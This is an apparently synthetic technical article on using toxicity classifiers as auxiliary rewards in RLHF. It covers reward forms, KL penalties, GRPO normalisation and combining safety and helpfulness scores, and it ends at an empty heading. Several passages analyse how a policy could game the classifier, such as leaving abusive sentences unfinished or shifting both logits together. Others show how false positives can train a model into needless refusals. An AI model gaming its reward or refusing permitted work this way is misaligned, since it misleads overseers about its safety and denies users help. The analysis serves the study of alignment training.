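# Toxicity classifiers as auxiliary rewards in RLHF: how a score becomes a penalty

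## What a toxicity classifier measures and where it enters RLHF

A toxicity classifier is a small machine-learning model that scores text for how rude, abusive or hateful it is. News publishers adopted such models in the late 2010s to moderate reader comments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A developer can combine the classifier's score with the second model's score so that abusive text lowers the total. Researchers call an added score like this an auxiliary reward.

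### From text to a score

A typical toxicity classifier is a neural network with one output for each class its designers chose, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Each output is a logit, an unbounded number that rises with the evidence for its class. A logit of 3.1 means little without the other class's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

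*Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023), a tutorial, reports a classifier's output for a harmless sentence in which a speaker tells Tommy that he didn't like the movie. The classifier, a hate-speech detector from Meta AI with the classes "nothate" and "hate", returned logits of 3.114 and −2.490. Since e^3.114 is about 22.5 and e^−2.490 about 0.083, the probability of "nothate" is 22.5 / (22.5 + 0.083), or 0.9963, and the probability of "hate" is 0.0037.

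With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Subtracting the toxic logit from the non-toxic one gives the logit margin m, here 5.604. Applying the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−m), to the margin gives the same 0.9963. The margin is also the natural logarithm of the odds, so the classifier's odds that the sentence is non-toxic are e^5.604, or about 271 to 1. Some classifiers have an output for each label, such as insult or threat, and apply the sigmoid to each output separately because a comment can be both.

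Fernando then tried a harsher sentence, in which the speaker calls the movie terrible, dumb and stupid. The logits were −0.692 and 0.372, the margin was −1.064, and the probability of "hate" was 0.74. The sentence doesn't attack a person or group, so the score is wrong by any ordinary definition of hate speech. One sentence can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates that the score reflects word patterns in the training data, which may differ from the dictionary meaning of the label.

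Whether 0.74 counts as a detection depends on the threshold, the cut-off above which a user of the classifier treats the text as toxic. The sentence would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The mathematics does not determine the threshold, so users have to judge whether it is worse to miss abuse or to flag innocent text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and found that researchers often set thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not report them.

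A toxicity score is calibrated if it matches real frequencies, so that about 70% of all texts scored 0.7 are toxic. Perspective's scores are not calibrated in this sense, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, and hardly any real collection of text is. Suppose a score of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, is accurate on such an even mixture. If only one text in a hundred is toxic where the score is applied, the same evidence supports odds of about 3 to 99, a probability near 3%. A badly calibrated score may still rank texts in the right order, which is enough for a filter with a well-chosen threshold. A reward also depends on the size of the score, because the developer adds it to another number.

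### Toxicity and harmfulness

Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. Toxicity concerns wording and tone, whereas harmfulness concerns what a text could help someone do. Hartmann and colleagues point out that hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. In practice, people use these labels loosely. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes the classifier Fernando used as separating "neutral" from "toxic" text.

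Text can be harmful without being rude. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that tells him to go to the zoo and steal one. The answer contains no rude words, but the paper's scheme classifies it as criminal planning. The paper also notes that Perspective has no category for illegal weapons or self-harm. Conversely, harmless text may score as toxic, as when a historian quotes a slur or a friend swears affectionately.

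Early work on RLHF grouped help with harmful goals and toxic language together. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses either by drawing the model into a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or by getting it to use toxic language. A toxicity classifier covers only the toxic language. If it is the only safety signal in training, the model receives no penalty for politely worded instructions for robbing a bank.

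### The scorers that developers use

Jigsaw's Perspective API, which opened in 2017 and closes on 31 December 2026, scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for related attributes such as threat and insult. It covers 18 languages and responds in about a tenth of a second. The second common choice is a classifier built on the compact language model RoBERTa, such as Meta's hate-speech detector, which anyone can download and run on the same machine as the model in training. Detoxify is an open package trained on data from three public competitions organised by Jigsaw, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

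Since 2023, guard models have taken over much of this role. A guard model is a larger classifier, usually a language model, that labels user requests or model responses as safe or unsafe under a written safety policy. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard at Meta because they found the moderation services unsuitable for chat. The services applied fixed rules and did not distinguish what a user asks from what an assistant answers. Llama Guard takes the conversation and a list of forbidden categories as input, and first generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that word serves as a continuous score, even though the model's output is text.

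Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained WildGuard on 87,000 examples to detect refusals as well as harmful requests and harmful responses. They treat refusal separately because a harm score alone cannot tell a useful assistant from an obstructive one. For example, the question "How to kill a Python process?" is about a computer program, so a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless.

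*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), describes a guard model with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so the user gets two thresholds from one model. The team introduced the controversial label after observing that doubling the share of safe training examples made the classifier move borderline texts from unsafe to safe. The boundary of "unsafe" therefore depends partly on the mixture of examples the developers chose. Insults, hate speech and offensive language form part of one Qwen3Guard category, "unethical acts", and other categories cover violence, illegal acts, self-harm and copyright.

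*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that outputs a written explanation along with its label. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a model that takes a safety policy in plain language and returns a calibrated score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Its designers intended it as a training reward from the start.

### The steps of RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI made standard with InstructGPT in 2022. A raw language model only continues text, so in the first step, supervised tuning, developers train it on roughly 10,000 example answers until it responds to questions.

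In the second step, people compare answers to the same prompt, and their choices are used to train a preference reward model that gives any answer a single score. Training usually models the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as the sigmoid of A's score minus B's. Only the difference matters, so the score has no natural zero, whereas a classifier's logit margin is zero at even odds. The two numbers are therefore on different scales.

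The third step is reinforcement learning. Here the language model in training goes by the name of policy (no relation to the written safety policy of a guard model). The policy samples a response y to a prompt x, the preference reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers keep a frozen copy from before this step, the reference policy, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. The objective to maximise is

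E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where r is the reward, π the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets the price. For a single sampled response the charge is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to give some answer, that logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer must earn 0.23 more reward to be worth the change. Without the KL penalty, a policy could satisfy a toxicity classifier by giving every user the same bland sentence.

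Two algorithms are common in this field, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO trains an additional model to predict the reward, raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds the prediction, and limits the size of each update. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the additional model.

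The classifier enters RLHF in the third step, when a sampled response is scored. Lambert writes that the reward may come from a learned model of human preferences "or any other classification model". Developers who want both combine the two scores, most simply with a weighted sum. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the basic update as the direction that makes a response more likely, multiplied by a measure of how good the response was. The algorithm uses the score only to scale that step and never needs access to the classifier's internals, so the classifier can be almost anything that returns a number, even a remote service such as Perspective.

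Developers also have to decide which text to score. When comparing base models, Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* scored only the generated text. Fernando's evaluation scored the dialogue and its summary together, so the score also depends on words that the policy did not write and cannot change.

Training recipes have grown much longer since 2022. Lambert describes current recipes that include several rounds of training, large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and a final stage that merges specialist models into one. Developers can add a toxicity classifier in the same way at any stage that still rewards sampled responses.

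### Why developers add a classifier

Tutorials give cost as the first reason for using a toxicity classifier. Fernando notes that paying people to label outputs throughout fine-tuning is expensive. The preference reward model already spares developers that expense, so this argument is weak on its own. Using a toxicity classifier saves money because someone else has already collected and paid for the labelled toxicity data, and the classifier is free to download.

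A better reason to use a separate classifier is that a developer who wants a stricter or more lenient assistant can change the classifier's weight or threshold without changing the preference data or the preference reward model. The separate safety score is convenient but not strictly necessary, because one preference model can learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for each as two datasets and found that a model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on a mixture learned both, and larger models handled a wider range of mixtures.

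Ordinary preference data also contains few pairs in which one answer is abusive, because language models rarely write toxic text. This gives a preference reward model little to learn from. Hugging Face measured the average toxicity of text from four small language models on a sample of prompts from a toxicity benchmark and got values between 0.008 and 0.020. Models with safety training produce even less. When the Qwen Team needed unsafe responses to train their guard model, they used a base model without safety training because the tuned ones rarely wrote any. Bai and colleagues collected more harmful examples by having crowdworkers look for bad behaviour and pick the more harmful response at each turn. They thought the resulting data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, since the conversations get steadily worse.

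A toxicity classifier has already been trained on toxic examples, but the shortage returns during RLHF because reinforcement learning can only act on text that the policy produces. If all the responses that GRPO samples for a prompt are equally clean, they all score at the group average, and the toxicity score provides no training signal. To address this, Hugging Face kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, which lead the model to produce abusive text more often. The Qwen Team sampled eight responses per prompt and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe.

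### Reward, filter or metric

Most published work uses the same classifier for other purposes. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 of the papers in their sample by how they used Perspective: 83 used it as a baseline, 50 to measure online discourse, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. None of their categories covers use as a reward.

A data filter removes text before the model learns from it. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer harmful and harmless prompts, kept only the answers that a version of Llama Guard classed as safe, and fine-tuned the same model on those answers. For the smallest model they tried, the share of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, fell from 68% to 40%. On that model, they report better safety than GRPO and similar reasoning ability, in about a seventh of the time. Because the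 dataset is fixed before fine-tuning begins, the model cannot search for text that the classifier misjudges.

An output filter checks a model's text before it reaches the user. Using WildGuard as the filter, Rao and colleagues cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, from 79.8% to 2.4%. The filter doesn't change the model, which remains as likely to write harmful text as before. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* argues for rewards because training should make the model itself safer, whereas a filter only checks its output.

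The effect of a classifier's mistake depends on how the classifier is used. If an output filter wrongly passes an abusive message, that message gets through once. In reinforcement learning, the same message receives full reward, so the next update makes similar messages more likely, and the process repeats over thousands of batches.

Using the classifier as a metric for the finished model can mislead developers if they also used it as a reward in training. Fernando used Meta's hate-speech detector both as the reward and as the measure of toxicity before and after training. Successful optimisation would lower that measure whether or not the summaries became less abusive. The Qwen Team avoided this problem by judging final safety with WildGuard and a much larger language model instead of their own guard model.

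## Deriving what each form of the score rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a single number as the reward for each text, so the developer chooses between the toxicity classifier's logit, its probability and its yes-or-no verdict. The three mostly rank texts in the same order, but they differ in how much more reward one text gets than another, and those differences determine what the trained model writes.

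### Five forms of the score

Let p be the classifier's probability that a response is toxic and m the logit margin. The table lists five forms of the reward and their values for Fernando's mild and harsh sentences about the movie.

| Form | Formula | Possible values | Mild sentence | Harsh sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | non-toxic logit alone | any number | 3.11 | −0.69 |
| Logit margin | m | any number | 5.60 | −1.06 |
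| Log-probability | log(1 − p) | 0 or below | −0.004 | −1.36 |
| Probability | 1 − p | 0 to 1 | 0.996 | 0.256 |
| Binary label | 1 if p is below a threshold (here 0.5), otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

The margin, the log-probability and the probability each determine the other two. The log-probability, for example, is the log-sigmoid of the margin. The binary label records only which side of the threshold a text falls on. The raw logit for one class has a weakness, because it can change when the probability does not, if both classes' logits shift by the same amount.

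Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the margin in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and rewarded a language model with the log odds that its text was positive. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) describes a mixed form, also for sentiment, that adds the binary label to the probability. A negative continuation of a film review earned 1 minus the probability of "negative", and a positive one earned 1 plus the probability of "positive". The reward is therefore the probability of positive sentiment, plus 1 if that probability is above 50%.

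### Penalties, rewards and constants

A penalty of −p and a reward of 1 − p differ by exactly 1 for every response, and this constant difference has no effect on the average update. Individual updates do differ. Lambert explains that a positive score makes the sampled response more likely and a negative score makes it less likely, so 1 − p pushes every sampled response up and −p pushes every one down. But the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so pushing all of them equally has no effect on average. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also uses the fact that subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the gradient, the direction of the update, unchanged.

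The constant does add noise in a single batch, since the algorithm sees only a few responses. PPO and GRPO reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, which is the predicted reward in PPO and the group's average in GRPO. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) describes a score that is positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. Zero has no special importance in that score once the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

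The constant does matter if some responses receive a fixed reward from another rule. Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to any text without a sentence ending in the right place. Suppose a developer added that rule to a toxicity reward. With the probability form, −1 is below the lowest possible toxicity reward, which is 0. With the margin form, −1 is above the reward for any response with a toxicity over 0.73, so the model could gain by leaving abusive sentences unfinished.

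A coding error can also turn a penalty into a reward. *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum, describes a course notebook that always used the first score in a list as the "nothate" logit. The software put the predicted class first, so for hateful text that score was the "hate" logit. One hateful text in the thread would have received a reward of 2.82 instead of −3.16, and the reward would have risen with the classifier's confidence that a text was hateful. A participant thought the damage was small because almost all the course's texts were non-toxic.

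### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the objective from the previous section is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all possible responses y. The policy that maximises it has a simple form. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

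J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof, and Ziegler and colleagues used the formula in 2019.

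Constants drop out of the formula because adding c to every reward multiplies every term, and therefore Z, by exp(c/β). Only the ratio R/β matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. With a margin reward, that is the text the classifier rates non-toxic by the largest margin. With a binary label, every text that passes ties for the highest score, so the policy can spread its probability among them in any way.

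Training does not necessarily reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(R/β). After training on 2 million continuations, their policies earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. A short run may therefore stop well before it reaches the policy given by the formula.

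### What each form multiplies by

With the log-probability form, exp(R/β) equals (1 − p) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the reference probability of each response is multiplied by the probability that it is non-toxic. By Bayes' rule, this gives the reference model conditioned on "non-toxic", which is the distribution you get by sampling its responses and keeping each one with probability 1 − p. Korbak and colleagues derive this as a case of Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the classifier's score as the evidence.

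At β = 0.1 the factor is (1 − p) to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers each had to find the response non-toxic. Korbak and colleagues also describe a hard filter for rules such as "never generate a curse word", which sets the probability of forbidden texts to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. The penalty from a binary label approaches this filter as β shrinks towards zero.

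With the margin form, the factor at β = 1 is the odds that the text is non-toxic, (1 − p)/p. This goes further than conditioning, because the extra division by p favours text that the classifier scores as exceptionally clean. The factor for a response with a toxicity score of 0.001 is about ten times as large as for one with 0.01, although few readers could tell the two apart.

The margin form has an advantage if the classifier is miscalibrated because toxic text is rarer in use than in the data behind the scores, as with Perspective. Every text's odds are then wrong by the same factor, which adds the same constant to every margin and doesn't change the optimum. Under the probability and log-probability forms, the error changes the differences in reward between texts.

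With the probability form, the reward lies between 0 and 1, so exp(R/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Training can therefore change the ratio of any two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Three responses as an example

Suppose the reference policy has only three possible responses to a prompt: clean, borderline and abusive. It gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the classifier scores their toxicity at 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99.

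For the probability form at β = 1, the factors are exp(0.99) = 2.691, exp(0.50) = 1.649 and exp(0.01) = 1.010. Multiplying them by the reference shares gives 1.884, 0.330 and 0.101, which add up to 2.315, so the abusive response's share is 0.101 / 2.315, or 4.4%. For the log-probability form, the products are 0.693, 0.100 and 0.001, and the abusive response's share is 0.001 / 0.794, or 0.13%. For the margin form, the factors are 99, 1 and 1/99, and the abusive response's share is 0.0015%.

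| Form | Clean, β = 1 | Borderline, β = 1 | Abusive, β = 1 | Abusive, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability | 81.4% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 0.0008% |
| Binary label (0.50 counts as toxic) | 86.4% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0.0006% |
| Log-probability | 87.3% | 12.6% | 0.13% | practically 0 |
| Margin | 99.7% | 0.29% | 0.0015% | practically 0 |

At β = 1, the cap on the probability form clearly limits the penalty. The abusive response starts at one-seventh of the clean one's share and cannot fall below about one-nineteenth of it. At β = 0.1, the cap is so high that it hardly matters. A bounded reward is therefore mild only if β is large compared with the reward's range.

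The two forms can penalize abusive text equally and still treat borderline text differently. If β for the probability form is about 0.21, the abusive response keeps 0.13%, the same as under the log-probability at β = 1, but the borderline response keeps only 2.6% instead of 12.6%. The log-probability treats borderline text as nearly acceptable and heavily penalizes only text the classifier is sure is toxic, whereas the probability form places borderline text exactly halfway between acceptable and abusive. Because much borderline text is harmless, a developer who worries about over-refusal or stilted language has a reason to prefer the log-probability.

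### Saturation near 0 and 1

The sigmoid function flattens at both ends, so once the classifier is confident, large changes in the margin produce tiny changes in the probability. A response with a toxicity of 0.99 earns only 0.009 more than one with 0.999 under the probability form, but 2.3 more under the log-probability or the margin. The probability form therefore barely rewards a model that writes extreme abuse for making it slightly less extreme, so training may be slow to start.

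A response with a toxicity of 0.001 receives 0.009 more reward than one with 0.01 under both the probability and log-probability forms, but 2.3 more under the margin. The log-probability therefore adds almost no reward once text is clean, while the margin keeps rewarding extra classifier confidence that means little to a reader. The margin is also unbounded, which makes it more exposed to heavy-tailed errors, meaning rare but very large scoring mistakes.

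Saturation makes the rewards of different responses nearly equal, so the KL penalty or random variation easily outweighs the difference. It does not block learning the way it can inside a neural network, because policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO do not send gradients through the classifier.

### The trouble with a lone raw logit

Softmax depends only on the difference between logits. If a classifier's logits are 3 and −2 for one text and 4 and −1 for another, both texts have the same probability of being toxic. With the non-toxic logit as the reward, the second text still gets 1 more. This multiplies its probability relative to the first by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

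In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) call this an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits. They used it by training image classifiers so that the combined size of the logits also indicated how typical an image was. Ordinary classifier training compares only the probabilities with the correct labels, so it doesn't determine the common shift a toxicity classifier gives each text.

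The raw logit splits exactly into two parts:

non-toxic logit = log(1 − p) + L, where L = log( e^(non-toxic logit) + e^(toxic logit) )

For clean text, log(1 − p) is almost zero, so nearly all of the raw-logit reward is L. Two clean responses therefore differ in reward almost entirely because they differ in L, which the classifier's training tied to toxicity only through the margin.

*Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, another DeepLearning.AI forum thread, has a small example with the same Meta classifier. The "nothate" and "hate" logits were 4.620 and −4.196 for "I do not hate you", and 4.708 and −4.150 for "I hate you". The probability of "nothate" was 0.9999 for both sentences, but its raw logit was 0.088 higher for "I hate you". The margin between the two logits was also slightly higher for "I hate you", so the classifier itself ranked the sentences wrongly. But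 about three-quarters of the raw-logit gap came from a shift common to both logits.

In practice the raw logit often works better than you would expect from this argument. Training pushes the two logits of a two-class network by equal and opposite amounts, so they tend to stay roughly equal in size and opposite in sign, which makes the raw logit about half the margin. For the six texts whose two logits appear in Fernando and the two forum threads, the raw logit was within 0.33 of half the margin, while the margins ranged from −6.0 to 8.9.

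This agreement holds for ordinary sentences, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward unusual ones. The policy might find wording that raises both logits together, which would earn reward without making its text less toxic. Subtracting the toxic logit prevents this and needs no extra classifier computation because the classifier already outputs it.

### Groups with identical labels

GRPO can learn only from differences between responses to the same prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives its update for a binary reward. If k of the G responses pass, the update is √(k(G − k)) / G times the difference between the average direction that favours passing responses and the average direction that favours failing ones. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33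 if one response out of eight fails, and zero if all of them pass or all of them fail.

In Bay and Yearick's study of mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a large real dataset. The same formula applies to a toxicity label, where the problem can be worse because toxic text is rare. If 2% of a policy's responses to a prompt count as toxic, a group of eight is unanimous 85% of the time. If the prompt provokes toxic text 30% of the time, the figure falls to 6%. This drop is the mathematical reason for choosing provocative prompts.

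Larger groups also help, but they take more computation. For a prompt with a 5% failure rate, Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight responses produces on average 54% of the update that a very large group would, and that reaching 95% takes 69 responses.

A continuous score avoids exact ties, since two responses that both pass will rarely have the same probability. But if all the responses are clean, their score differences may be mostly noise. Software for GRPO lets developers watch for tied rewards. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), written for image-generating models, advises that if the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward stays above, say, 0.5, this is a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen tasks. When the toxicity labels are tied but are only one part of a combined reward, the other part can still separate the responses, but the update then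 contains no information about toxicity.

### What normalising does and does not undo

Developers often normalise rewards by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues did this once, before training, so that the reward had mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference model. Subtracting the mean shifts every reward by the same constant, so it does not change the optimum. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation.

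That effect can be large for a classifier. Suppose 1% of reference responses have a toxicity near 1 and the rest near 0. The standard deviation of the probability form is then about 0.1, so normalising turns β = 1 into an effective β of 0.1. In the three-response example, a change of that size cut the probability of the abusive response from 4.4% to 0.0008%. A published value of β is therefore of little use unless the developers also state how they scaled the reward.

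Ziegler and colleagues sometimes varied β to keep the KL divergence near a target, which was 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in their sentiment experiment. The algorithm raised β when the policy had moved further than the target and lowered it otherwise, by at most 2% per step. Faal and colleagues used a similar rule with a target of 18 nats and a starting β of 0.1. Under such a rule, doubling the reward eventually doubles β, so the reward's scale stops mattering and only its shape does. Because β changes during training, the cap of exp(1/β) on the probability form is not known in advance.

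GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation. Suppose one group of four responses has toxicities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99, and another has 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. After normalisation, both groups have the same scores, 0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the last. Training therefore penalises whatever raised the classifier's output by 0.001 in the second group as heavily as the abuse in the first.

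*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports the same weakness for preference reward models, whose scores are continuous and noisy. Dropping the division improved results with those models but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. For binary toxicity labels, the division is useful because it gives more weight to prompts that rarely produce abuse. A group with one toxic response in eight gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* interprets the division as an automatic adjustment of the step size.

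Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes settings that turn off the division or use the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Either setting would keep the second group above from counting as much as the first. The implementation also sets β to zero by default, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies. How far the policy drifts from the reference policy then depends on the learning rate, the limits on each update and when the developer stops training.

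Normalising cannot create a difference between responses that all have the same label. It also cannot correct the raw logit, because it subtracts the same number from every score in the group, while the unwanted shift varies from response to response. It does not change the shape of the reward either, so a borderline text that scores halfway between clean and abusive before normalising still does afterwards.

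### Hugging Face's detoxification example

The best-known public example of a classifier reward comes from the documentation of TRL, the reinforcement learning library maintained by Hugging Face. The classifier is Meta's RoBERTa hate-speech detector, the one in Fernando's tutorial, and the algorithm is PPO. After the classifier has scored a batch of responses, one line computes the rewards:

```
rewards = (logits[:, 0]).tolist()
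```

The colon selects every response in the batch and the 0 selects the first class, "nothate", so each response's reward is the raw "nothate" logit alone. The line does not have the course notebook's sorting error because it takes the logits directly from the model, where the class order is fixed.

Hugging Face tried the softmax probability of the neutral label, the log of the toxicity score and the raw logit, and found that training converged most smoothly with the raw logit. It gives no scores for the other two forms. It also does not mention adjusting β between them, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The probability ranges from 0 to 1, whereas the raw logits printed for this classifier run from about −3 to 5, so with the same β the raw logit is a reward roughly eight times as strong. The smoother convergence may be due to the raw logit's scale, its lack of saturation or both.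 The margin has the same advantages, so neither explanation is a reason to prefer the raw logit to it.

Hugging Face took prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3 from the public RealToxicityPrompts dataset and cut them to between 10 and 15 tokens. Longer prompts made the model write more toxic text, and prompt length did not affect convergence. The team trained three models, with 125 million, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. They chose the smallest because it was the most toxic of four small models they compared. To fit the largest on a single graphics card, they used a lower-precision number format and had the policy and the reference policy share some frozen layers.

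For the test, Hugging Face took 400 toxic comments from a different dataset, had each model continue them for 30 tokens, and measured the toxicity of the continuations.

| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Change | Standard deviation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 | −29% | 0.300, 0.251 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | −51% | 0.318, 0.210 |
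| 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | −11% | 0.303, 0.280 |

Given the spread of the scores and 400 texts per model, the standard error of each difference is about 0.02 if the two sets of scores are independent. The drop is about five standard errors for the 2.7-billion model and about two and a half for the smallest. It is less than one for the 6-billion model, so those data are compatible with no improvement. Each result also comes from a single published model, and the learning rates differed.

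The standard deviations are also evidence of saturation. A score that was always 0 or 1 and had a mean of 0.163 would have a standard deviation of 0.37. The smallest model's 0.30 is not far below that, which indicates that many of its scores are close to 0 or 1, where the probability form distinguishes poorly between texts.

Hugging Face measured toxicity with its evaluation package, whose default scorer is the same RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward, so the result has the same weakness as Fernando's. Hugging Face was cautious about the largest model. It suggested larger batches and fewer shared layers, and warned that too high a learning rate could make large models collapse. It also recommended comparing outputs for fairness and diversity before using the detoxified models, because toxicity classifiers have known biases and reducing toxicity can narrow what a model writes about.

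## How developers combine the classifier with the helpfulness reward

Hugging Face trained its models on the classifier's score alone. A chat assistant also has to be useful, so its developers score every response at least twice, once for quality with the preference reward model and once for safety. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines these scores into one reward. It determines how much a high quality score can offset a low safety score.

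Most published rules for combining the classifier with the helpfulness reward come from companies and university groups describing how they trained a particular model. Such a report is good evidence that the recipe is workable and that the finished model behaved better than the one before it. It seldom shows what caused the improvement, because developers tend to change the training data, the supervised tuning and the reward at the same time. To isolate the effect of the combination rule, they would have to train two models that differ only in that rule.

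One example can go through all the rules. A user has received an insulting email and asks for a sharp reply. Three possible responses have these scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s |
|---|---|---|
| A, a firm but civil reply | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B, a witty reply full of insults | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C, a refusal | 0.15 | 0.99 |

If the safety score comes from a toxicity classifier, s is simply 1 − p.

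### The weighted sum

The simplest rule is

R = h + w · s

where the developer chooses the weight w. At w = 1 the totals are 1.65 for A, 1.05 for B and 1.14 for C, so training favours the civil reply. At w = 0.2 they are 0.89, 0.97 and 0.35, and training favours the insults. A overtakes B at a weight of about 0.29, and the refusal overtakes A only at 13.75.

That margin depends on the classifier scoring A accurately. If it mistakes A's firm tone for hostility and gives A a safety score of 0.40, the refusal scores higher at w = 1, by 1.14 to 1.10. A weight that works for accurate scores can therefore teach a model to refuse wherever the classifier tends to give false positives.

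Preference scores have no fixed scale, so a weight of 1 can have a different effect in different projects. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind handled this for Sparrow, a research chat assistant. One model scored how much people would like a response, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed each rule on a list, such as a ban on insults. DeepMind averaged the rule scores, normalised each of the two signals by its own running mean and standard deviation, and then added the two signals and small rewards for valid and concise text.

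Normalising this way sets the weight implicitly, and the weight changes during training. If 10% of responses break a rule and score 0 while the rest score 1, normalising multiplies the penalty for a violation by 3.3. Once violations fall to 1%, the multiplier is 10, so each remaining violation cancels out more of the helpfulness reward. Normalising also doesn't account for how hard each reward is to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of GRPO, that methods which treat both rewards alike push the policy towards the easier one.

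DeepMind varied one part of Sparrow's training at a time. Training on the preference score alone made people like Sparrow's answers much more, but users who tried to provoke rule-breaking succeeded more often. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding provocative conversations to the training prompts, and doing both gave the lowest rate. However, Sparrow was no better than the baselines at avoiding insults and stereotypes. DeepMind suspected this was because it had collected fewer examples for these rules, to protect the people writing them.

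### Fitting the weights to written rules

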